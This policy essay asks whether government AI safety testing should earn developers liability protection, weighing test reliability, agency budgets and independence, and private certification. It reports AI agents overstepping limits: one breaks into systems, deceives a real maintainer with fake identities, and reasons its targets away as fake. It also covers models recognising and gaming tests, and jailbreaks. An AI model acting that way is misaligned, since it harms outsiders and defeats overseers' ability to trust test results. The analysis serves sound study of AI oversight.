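After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it. The tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. That helps people who use ChatGPT, but a business that builds its own product on the model usually supplies its own instructions and software.

Suppose an agency tests a model inside ChatGPT and finds that it breaks into something it shouldn't in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. The debt collector from the hospital case then runs the same model in its own agent, where the rate is 1 in 1,000. If the agent does 50,000 searches a year, it will break in about 50 times a year, compared with once every two years at the rate the agency found. The agency's measurement was correct, but a court could learn very little from it about the agent that killed the patient.

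Developers also change models that are already on sale. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later admitted that it had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. If an agency had tested GPT-4o in March, its results would not have covered the updated model, which had the same name but behaved noticeably differently.

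Anyone with a copy of an open model can change it by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. In October 2026, UK AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open models for working with proteins, as some developers had done, was an effective safeguard but might not survive fine-tuning.

A statute could end the protection whenever a model changed materially, but someone would have to decide which changes are material. Illinois bill SB 3444 largely left that decision to the developer.

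### Could protection cover only the tested risks?

A supporter of liability protection could accept all of this and reply that the law should protect a developer only against claims about risks an agency has tested for. Under that rule, the Raines could still sue. A developer whose model had done well in a test on biological weapons would be protected if a terrorist later used the model to make such a weapon.

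This proposal is much better than SB 3444, which didn't require the agency to test anything. It also meets the condition, drawn from drug and pesticide law, that the agency has studied the risk in dispute. It would block very few of the claims in the table, but that also means it would do little for a company facing dozens of lawsuits about chatbot conversations. Developers would benefit mainly in rare catastrophes, where the claims could be large enough to bankrupt them.

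Even if a good test result were perfectly reliable within its category, it would be hard to say which harms belong to that category. In the hospital case, the developer's lawyers would call the death a cybersecurity harm, because it began with a break-in and the agency had tested for cybersecurity. The family's lawyers would answer that the agency had tested whether the model could hack when told to, and that no one had told it to in this case. They might also argue that the patient died of a medication error, not a cybersecurity harm.

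A test would settle the argument if it showed that a model can't break into a hospital's computers even when ordered to, because the model then couldn't do so on its own initiative either. But the strongest models can now carry out long attacks at least some of the time, so an agency will seldom be able to report that they can't. A reassuring result would have to be about what the model tends to do or how well its safeguards work. Such results depend much more on the exact test set-up and apply to fewer situations.

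Attacks that combine tested and untested harms are awkward too. A man might use a chatbot to plan an attack on a concert, then kill three people with a toxic gas and shoot five others dead. If an agency had tested the chatbot's safeguards against chemical weapons but not against shootings, only the families of the five could sue the developer, even though all eight people died in one attack that the man planned in one conversation. This has some logic, because the government had checked only one of the two dangers, but it would be hard to explain to the families of the other three.

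### Who would decide?

Congress could write the categories into a statute, but short phrases would be too vague. If it borrowed NIST's wording, "such as" would leave the list open, and "cybersecurity" would not distinguish between a criminal who uses a model to hack and a model that hacks on its own. Developers would have a reason to lobby for broad categories, because they would get more protection for the same test.

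The agency knows best what it tested, but asking it after someone has died is risky because its staff would then be deciding who wins a lawsuit. The agency could avoid this by recording the scope of its tests in a certificate before release. The certificate would name the model version, the tools it had, the safeguards that were on, and the behavior tested, such as whether the agent attacks outside systems when it gets stuck on an ordinary office task. People could still bring ordinary claims over anything not on the certificate.

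A judge would still have to apply the certificate to the facts. The Supreme Court gave judges a similar job in *Merck v. Albrecht*, where it left them to decide whether the FDA had knowingly refused a warning. Those judges can read the letters between the company and the FDA, but a judge in an AI case might face a classified test and a private framework.

The developer should probably have to prove that the certificate covers the claim, because it wants the protection and has most of the records. The timing of the ruling also matters, because if the judge ruled before the two sides exchanged documents, the family in the hospital case might never learn that the developer gave the model new tools a week after the agency tested it.

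## What does a clean test result show?

A clean result shows that the testers found no failure in the version they had, with the effort they made. It is decent evidence that the model doesn't fail often, but poor evidence about rare failures, which can still hurt a lot of people when a model has hundreds of millions of users. The evidence is weaker still if the model can recognise a test. So even if an agency had certified that it tested exactly the risk in dispute, a judge would need to know how the agency got its result.

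### How hard did the testers try?

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers try different prompts, give the model tools, let it work for longer, allow repeated attempts, and sometimes train it further on the kind of task being tested. If they do little of this, the model may fail at tasks it could have done, so a dangerous model can get a clean result.

Suppose a model can break into a certain network in 1 of every 10 attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably see it fail, but a criminal can keep trying for as long as he likes. If the tester lets it try 20 times, he has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success, because the chance of 20 failures in a row is 0.9^20, or 12%.

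Poor tools can hide an ability completely, since a model without a working command line can't do much hacking, however much it knows. Further training matters most for open models, which anyone can train. Testing a model with good tools and further training takes time, and the American order on testing gives the government at most 30 days.

Some weak results come from ordinary faults in the test. In 2025, UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own automated safety tests and found problems such as refusals and faulty use of tools. A model that refuses to write an attack gets the same score as one that can't, unless somebody reads the transcript.

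UK AISI has also measured how much effort changes the result. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. They let the models use far more tokens than usual. Tokens are the chunks of text, often a bit shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. A model could summarise its earlier work when it ran out of room and, in the five main sets, submit up to 999 answers to a problem.

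On a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Results differed widely between models, though, and the mathematics set had only 12 problems. A small budget also doesn't always understate a model's ability by much, since extra tokens added only about 0.3 points on a set of software engineering tasks and on a set of medical questions.

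A limited test budget seems to hide some of a model's ability at hacking, which is what the agencies test most. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 hacking challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit, so the testers did not find out how good the models could get. Newer models also tended to reach higher scores with large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may understate each new generation by more than the last.

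Letting the models submit more than one answer added between 6 and 17 points on the five main sets, partly because the researchers gave credit if any of the answers was right. This generous scoring is fairly realistic for hacking, because a hacker finds out immediately whether an attack has worked, whereas a student with ten answers to a mathematics problem doesn't know which to hand in.

The researchers used simple methods and did not train the models further, so someone who tried harder might find more capabilities in the same models. A newer version of a model might also do better. About a month after Claude Mythos Preview finished UK AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model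 had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

How much this matters in a lawsuit depends on who caused the harm. If a well-funded gang spent weeks getting a model to attack a bank, a test with a small budget would be nearly useless as evidence of safety. In the hospital case, the debt collector was not trying to hack anyone, so the family would care more about how often the model does something dangerous during ordinary work than about the most it could do.

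### What can 1,000 clean trials rule out?

Suppose an agency gives a model 1,000 requests it should refuse, and the model refuses them all. Its failure rate might be zero, or just too low for the test to detect.

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 trials without a failure is (1 − p)^1,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 0.3%, so a model that failed 0.3% of the time would pass all 1,000 trials only about 1 time in 20. Statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After n trials without a failure, this bound is roughly 3/n.

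OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them made one comparable request, a failure rate of 0.3% would produce 3.6 million failures. The real number could be zero, and many failures would harm nobody, but the test can't rule out 3.6 million. To lower that bound to 100 failures, the agency would need about 36 million clean trials.

The same arithmetic applies to the hospital case. If the debt collector's agent breaks in during 1 of every 1,000 searches, it will do so about 50 times a year. Yet it would have a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of completing a test of 1,000 such searches without a break-in.

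These calculations assume several things, most importantly that the trials resemble real use. Experts write most test requests, while real users write in slang and in dozens of languages, and some talk to a chatbot for months. Suppose the test leaves out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, and the model fails on a tenth of those requests. It would then fail 1.2 million times in 1.2 billion requests, and repeating the same test would not reveal any of those failures.

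The trials also have to be independent. If the agency wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, the 1,000 trials might provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the bound would rise to about 3%. And the testers have to notice every failure. If their grading software misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.6%.

Clinical trials have the same statistical limit, which is one reason serious side effects are often discovered after approval. But drug companies have a better sample than AI testers do, because they give the actual drug, at the intended dose, to people who have the disease. Trial participants aren't a random sample of future patients, but doctors know who was left out, and the label can warn about it. AI testers have no comparable list of the ways people will use a model.

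People who attack AI models also search for requests that make a model fail, whereas patients don't look for a dose that will poison them. Attackers therefore find failures much more often than random trials would. Unlike a rare side effect, a successful attack can spread, because the attacker can post the method online and thousands of others can copy it the same day.

### Models that can recognise a test

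An AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and it may behave differently as a result. A patient's liver, by contrast, works the same way whether or not the patient is in a clinical trial. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. Its engineers did this on purpose, but an AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

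In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models to tell them apart. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

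Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 transcripts and 12 models. They also chose the questions that worked best for each model, because they found that a fixed set could make some models look less aware than they were. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

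A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may do so without changing its behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what models recognise without help. They also cite evidence that recognition sometimes matters. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Several research teams have changed how safely models behave by altering the internal signals linked to this awareness.

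Agents can also find clues in the test equipment. In April 2026 UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute and one of its operators, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. The model may behave well because it suspects someone is checking, so the test understates the danger. But if it concludes that the people and computers it is dealing with are fake, it may do things it would never do to real ones, and the test exaggerates the danger. After an accident in July 2026, UK AISI had to work out whether something like this had happened.

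### The UK AISI incident

UK AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to break in and find protected data. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all runs within an hour.

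They found that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

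UK AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI explained that in one of these, its model had reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public.

UK AISI accepted part of the blame. It had set up some tasks wrongly, so the agent concluded that it couldn't succeed within the rules. It also hadn't given instructions on internet use, and nobody monitored the runs as they happened. But the agent broke the rules even in some runs where it had everything it needed to finish the task properly.

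In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The attack would be less worrying if the model had good reason to think they were. UK AISI therefore investigated further and published a summary in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

The full results are in a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the attack with a simulated internet, starting just before the agent submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task works partly from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

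After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly, saying that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when they let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every replay, even with 16 edits. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The agent's reasons for concluding that the maintainer was fake were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human programmers use such files. All of the clearly bad arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the agent continue, and they describe this pattern as a form of "motivated reasoning".

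They then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether other models would attack outsiders. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
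| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models got a clean result, but it isn't clear that either is safe. GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because an obstacle blocked it, such as an account it couldn't create, so it might attack where attacking is easier. OpenAI's next two models in the table attacked more often.

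Opus 5.5 stopped for better reasons. Luck can't explain its score either. Even if the 100 challenges count as only 100 independent trials, the upper bound on its attack rate is about 3%, far below Mythos 5's 60%. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. After reading transcripts of the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues thought this suspicion might explain part of Opus 5.5's improvement, because models that had it generally didn't attack. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training.

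Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either side could be right, or partly right. The disagreement matters for liability because a developer would want to show a jury the 0% result, and the family in the hospital case would reply that the debt collector's agent had no reason to think anyone was watching.

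GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful with real people, in which case 32% is too high. Even so, the attacks were outside its assigned task.

The investigation covered only hacking challenges, so nobody knows how often these models would do something similar in an office. The researchers also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour, and they didn't have the developers' training records. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, is due to carry out an independent review.

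### Finding a flaw is stronger evidence

Government tests have been most useful when they found something wrong. OpenAI repaired the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent and strengthened its biological safeguards in response to UK AISI's reports, but it didn't finish all of this before release. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card, a technical document published with the model, that one jailbreak UK AISI had found got past every layer of protection and was still "being patched". NIST says that Anthropic has also described specific security improvements that resulted from the two agencies' work.

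CAISI's staff took over an agent in about half of their attempts, which proved that a takeover was possible, whatever the sample size. To show that the agent is safe, a clean result would have to support a claim about all the attacks that nobody tried.

A hypothetical example shows how big the difference can be. Suppose half of all new models have a certain dangerous flaw. The agency's test finds it in 60% of the models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 2% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, the test reports the flaw in 300 of the 500 that have it and in 10 of the 500 that don't. So 97% of the models with a bad result have the flaw (300 of 310), but so do 29% of the models with a clean result (200 of 690).

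So a bad result raises the chance of a flaw from 50% to 97%, while a clean one lowers it only to 29%. A clean result from a better test would be much stronger evidence. If the test caught 95% of the flawed models, only 5% of models with clean results would have the flaw. If it caught 20% of them, the figure would be 45%, and the agency would learn almost nothing from a clean result. Weak elicitation lowers the share of flaws a test catches, and evaluation awareness can lower it too.

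The details of a test affect how much a clean result shows. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed case of sabotage. But two of the models often refused to take part in the research, so they had no chance to sabotage it in those cases.

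A bad result can also mislead. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a high score may partly measure how well a model exploits the test. Testers may also have switched off safeguards that every customer's version has. A model that attacks someone in a simulation may have realised that nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence. After all, Mythos 5 dismissed its targets as simulated when they were real people.

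A developer that fixes the problems testers find makes its model safer and deserves credit for that in a negligence case. If the agency then retests the model and finds nothing, that is good evidence that the old attacks no longer work, but much weaker evidence that the model would resist attacks the agency hasn't thought of.

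## Do the testing agencies have the resources and independence of the FDA?

No. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, less than half of 1% of what the FDA spends on human drugs. UK AISI has several times as much as CAISI, and may spend about as much per model as the FDA does per drug application. But neither AI agency can demand data from a developer or inspect its premises. The White House has also become closely involved in running CAISI, though the FDA has problems with independence too, since the companies it regulates fund about two thirds of its drug budget.

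### Budgets, staff and powers

The table separates the FDA's work on human drugs from the rest of the agency, which also regulates food, medical devices, vaccines and tobacco. The British and FDA figures are rounded official numbers for the mid-2020s.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | FDA, human drugs | Whole FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | £66 million (about $85 million) | About $2.3 billion | About $6.8 billion |
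| Staff | Enough money for about 43 specialists | More than 100 technical staff | About 5,000 | About 16,000 |
| Products reviewed a year | About 23 evaluations | About 15 models | About 150 new drug applications, plus generics | Thousands, mostly devices |
| Time per review | One to five weeks for recent public reports | A week to several months | Target of 6 or 10 months | From about 3 months for most devices |
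| Source of funds | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | About two thirds from company fees | Slightly over half from company fees |
| Power to demand data | None | None | Yes, and it can refuse approval without them | Yes, but it varies by product |
| Power to inspect | None | None | Factories and trial sites | Also food plants and device makers |

CAISI could employ at most about 43 technical staff for a year on $15 million, with nothing left for computing. This estimate is based on work by IFP, a think tank, which puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year.

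The figure of 23 evaluations a year is also an estimate, based on NIST's report of "more than 40" by May 2026, 21 months after the centre signed its first agreements with developers. At that rate, the centre has about $650,000 and two specialists per evaluation. UK AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years, so it has about $5.7 million and seven technical staff per model. The FDA has about $15 million and 33 people per new drug application.

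These ratios are very rough. The FDA's drug staff also inspect factories, monitor drugs already on sale and review generics. If the 800 or so generics the FDA approves in a typical year count as products, the cost falls to about $2.4 million each, less than half of UK AISI's figure. If only the 46 entirely new drugs it approved in 2025 count, the cost is $50 million each. UK AISI's figure overstates the cost of testing because it includes spending on research and grants. The AI agencies see so few models that five more or fewer in a year would change their ratios a lot.

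The ratios also exclude company spending. A drug company runs and pays for its own trials, and FDA staff check the results. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2018 that the main trials behind a new drug cost a median of $19 million each. AI developers also run tests, but they don't have to share the results with the government, so the agencies have to produce much of their own evidence.

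### How much money would be enough?

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of the work the administration has assigned it, and $84 million to do all of it. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. An older proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, put the annual cost of an expanded centre at $67 million to $155 million, with up to $275 million more to set it up.

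Some lawmakers want to go well beyond the administration's request. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year and move the centre out of NIST, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). At the current rate of testing, this would be about $4.3 million per evaluation, close to the British figure. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

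A narrower House bill, H.R. 9363, would give the centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, who also co-wrote the draft act, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, agreed that the centre could use more money and said it was hard to recruit testers who could earn far more in the private sector.

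### Who runs CAISSI?

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, but Burns lasted only four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, and that observers attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

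The department then appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*).

The Associated Press reported on November 8 that CAISSI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

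The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers.

A few weeks earlier, the news site The Information had reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department made the move necessary. Reuters relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but couldn't immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. The AP may have been describing the same change, and it isn't clear whether all three officials have moved.

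Kratsios and Cairncross already had a role at the centre. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited them about six months earlier to help manage it. So the White House was probably involved well before anyone reported the transfer.

### What CAISSI still publishes

CAISI still publishes some research, so the AP's statement that it has stopped is too broad. After reports in June that the administration had told the centre to stop releasing its findings, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross to ask that it resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The centre then published assessments of three models between July and September. In October it issued voluntary guidance with the NSA and CISA on what to do when an AI agent acts without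 authorisation (NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, 2026). It is also taking comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks.

All three assessments, however, were of Chinese models. NIST's list of the centre's publications shows no comparable report on an American model in 2026. This is a problem for a proposal to protect American developers, because a court would need the results that CAISI no longer seems to release. The lack of reports also hurts developers whose models did well, since they have no official report to cite.

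The reports on Chinese models are still valuable. Anthropic tested one of the three models, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with the maker of GLM-5.3, so readers have reason to want a second opinion from someone who doesn't sell models, and CAISI had published its own assessment 12 days earlier.

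### Three ways to lose independence

A developer can withdraw an agency's access. Suppose CAISSI publishes a harsh report on a model from Merrow, the invented developer. Merrow could refuse to hand over its next model before release, and the testers would know this while writing the report. Even a government agency with an obvious need may have to wait for access. IFP notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids and other critical systems, still didn't have Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it.

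Testers don't need permission to examine an open model, because they can download it. This may be partly why the centre's harshest public findings have been about Chinese open models, but politics is an equally plausible reason. The centre's official mission includes assessing "adversary" systems and protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. An agency with that mission has a reason to publicise weaknesses in Chinese models and keep quiet about those in American ones.

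Political direction can also hurt an American company. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to remove safeguards that stopped the military from using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court later ruled against the designation, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. If CAISI had found a serious flaw in an Anthropic model during this dispute, both Anthropic and a jury could reasonably have wondered whether the finding was political. Administration officials defend dividing oversight among several departments and White House offices on the grounds that AI affects so many industries.

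UK AISI isn't independent of politicians either. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day.

The third problem is that staff move between the agencies and the companies. The people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for a developer, and many could go back for much higher pay. IFP gives $195,200 as the top ordinary federal salary in Washington. A tester who hopes to join Merrow next year might hesitate to embarrass it. But an agency that hired nobody from the industry would struggle to test models well. The agency could instead bar testers from working on a former employer's models and make them wait before joining a company whose models they had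 judged.

### Is the FDA any more independent?

The FDA depends on fees from the drug industry. In fiscal 2026 it charged about $4.7 million for a new drug application with clinical data, plus annual fees on drugs already on the market. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA and the industry negotiate a package that includes review deadlines. If the fees lapsed, the agency would lose most of the money for its drug reviewers. So the industry has a lot of influence over how fast the FDA works. Downing's study of new drugs found more safety problems among those the agency approved close to a deadline.

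But one company can't use the fees to punish the FDA. The law requires the company to pay, the FDA keeps the money even if it rejects the drug, and the company can't sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval. Merrow, by contrast, could skip CAISSI's next test.

Politicians have interfered with the FDA as well. In 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled its decision to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. FDA staff also move to industry. In a 2016 study in *The BMJ*, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad found that 15 of 26 cancer and blood-disease reviewers who had left the agency went on to work or consult for drug companies.

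The FDA has also lost many staff. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs. It said the cuts would spare reviewers and inspectors, but by that November the drug centre had lost more than 1,000 staff to layoffs and resignations. Five people, including acting directors, led the drug centre in 2025. CAISI's turnover looks less unusual by comparison, although the FDA still had thousands of employees and a statute defining its duties.

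The FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, in 2021, although none of its 11 outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed the drug worked. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen, the manufacturer. But the FDA had published its own statistician's objections before the decision, so doctors and insurers could judge the evidence for themselves. If a CAISI tester objected to a favourable finding about an American model, the public would probably never hear about it.

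The FDA's public record makes its decisions easier to trust than an unpublished CAISI result, even when the FDA is badly run.

### Can a small team learn more?

A supporter of the AI agencies could reply that an agency's size is a poor measure of how much it learns. The FDA mostly reviews evidence that companies produce, while UK AISI's own staff attack the product. A few dozen experts with deep access to a model may well learn more about it than hundreds of officials reading a file.

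UK AISI's record strongly supports this argument. By the end of 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and had measured how much harder they were becoming to find. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later. The FDA has no close equivalent of this work, in which government staff look for ways to make a product fail and the manufacturer fixes it within days.

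The institute has also published findings that embarrassed developers it relies on for access, including its reports on the attacks by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the Mythos 5 case, it also disclosed its own mistakes. These publications are better evidence of its independence than anything in its legal status, though outsiders can't know what it chose not to publish.

Small teams can also be fast. The two agencies published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 a week after the model's release. They found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. But NIST called the results preliminary. The way the developer hosted the model limited which tests the agencies could run, and the estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single set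 of 41 tasks.

The reply is right about how much a small team can learn from one model, but liability protection would require that work for every protected version. If five developers each made a material change to a model every month, and the law required a new test each time, there would be 60 versions to test a year. Even if UK AISI spent its whole budget on these tests, it would have £1.1 million and fewer than two technical staff for each version, and CAISI would have $250,000. The agencies could skip the small changes, but in April 2025 a routine update made GPT-4o dangerously flattering.

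The testers also have no right to see what a developer chooses not to share. A company that applies for drug approval must give the FDA everything it knows that bears on the drug's safety, including results from failed trials. But if Merrow's engineers had already watched their model break into a hospital's network in an internal test, Merrow could hand the model to UK AISI without mentioning the break-in, and the testers would have to discover the problem on their own.

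## What is the case for giving tested models some protection?

Liability protection could give developers a reason to tell the testers what they now keep to themselves. If Merrow tells an agency that its model broke into a hospital's network in an internal test, the family's lawyers may later obtain that disclosure, but they will find nothing if Merrow never runs the test. A law that protected only developers who disclosed everything would reward honesty. It would also give the agency some leverage, because a developer that refused to hand over its next model would lose its protection.

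Several leading developers already have agreements with the American testing centre, so protection would reward them for giving access to their models, which they do anyway. It could still encourage them to share embarrassing internal results. A stronger objection is that Congress could require both access and disclosure, as it does for drugs, without limiting injured people's claims. Supporters can answer that Congress hasn't done this, and that a voluntary bargain may be the only kind available in the near future.

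### Ball's plan for private certification

Dean Ball worked out a bargain of this kind when he was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that promoted California's SB 813. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the job of checking developers to private bodies instead of a government agency. For Merrow it would work like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private certifiers that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
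2. Merrow chooses a certifier, meets its published safety and security standards, and goes through an audit every year.
3. In return, nobody can sue Merrow in tort (the area of law that includes negligence and product liability) for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.
4. Merrow loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier finds that it has broken the standards.
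5. The commission audits the certifiers too, and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

Ball prefers private bodies partly because he expects Congress to underfund a public one, even if both parties support it. The American centre's $10 million budget suggests he is right about that. He also wants several certifiers to compete, so that they find cheaper and better ways to check a developer.

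Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, Ball proposes that when a certifier loses its licence, every developer it certified loses protection. If a rival caused a disaster and the careless certifier it shared with Merrow lost its licence, Merrow would lose its protection too, so it has a reason to choose a strict certifier. But if one certifier covered four of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission would be under strong pressure not to do it.

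The protection is narrower than it sounds. It doesn't cover claims under consumer protection statutes, so the eight states suing OpenAI could continue their lawsuits. It also doesn't cover harm from a company's own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from its developer's test environment and harms strangers. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face 15 months later.

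The hospital case would depend on what "misuse" means. The family would argue that nobody misused the model, because the debt collector never asked for a break-in, while the developer would argue that running such an agent unsupervised was misuse.

Ball also offers weaker versions. In one, full protection applies only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above it, the developer gets either a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care or no protection. SB 3444 did the reverse and protected developers only in the largest disasters. Another version replaces immunity from some tort claims with a rebuttable presumption against all of them. Ball expects some companies to forgo certification under that version. If certification cost Merrow $3 million a year and the presumption saved it only $2 million in expected damages, Merrow would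 have no financial reason to join.

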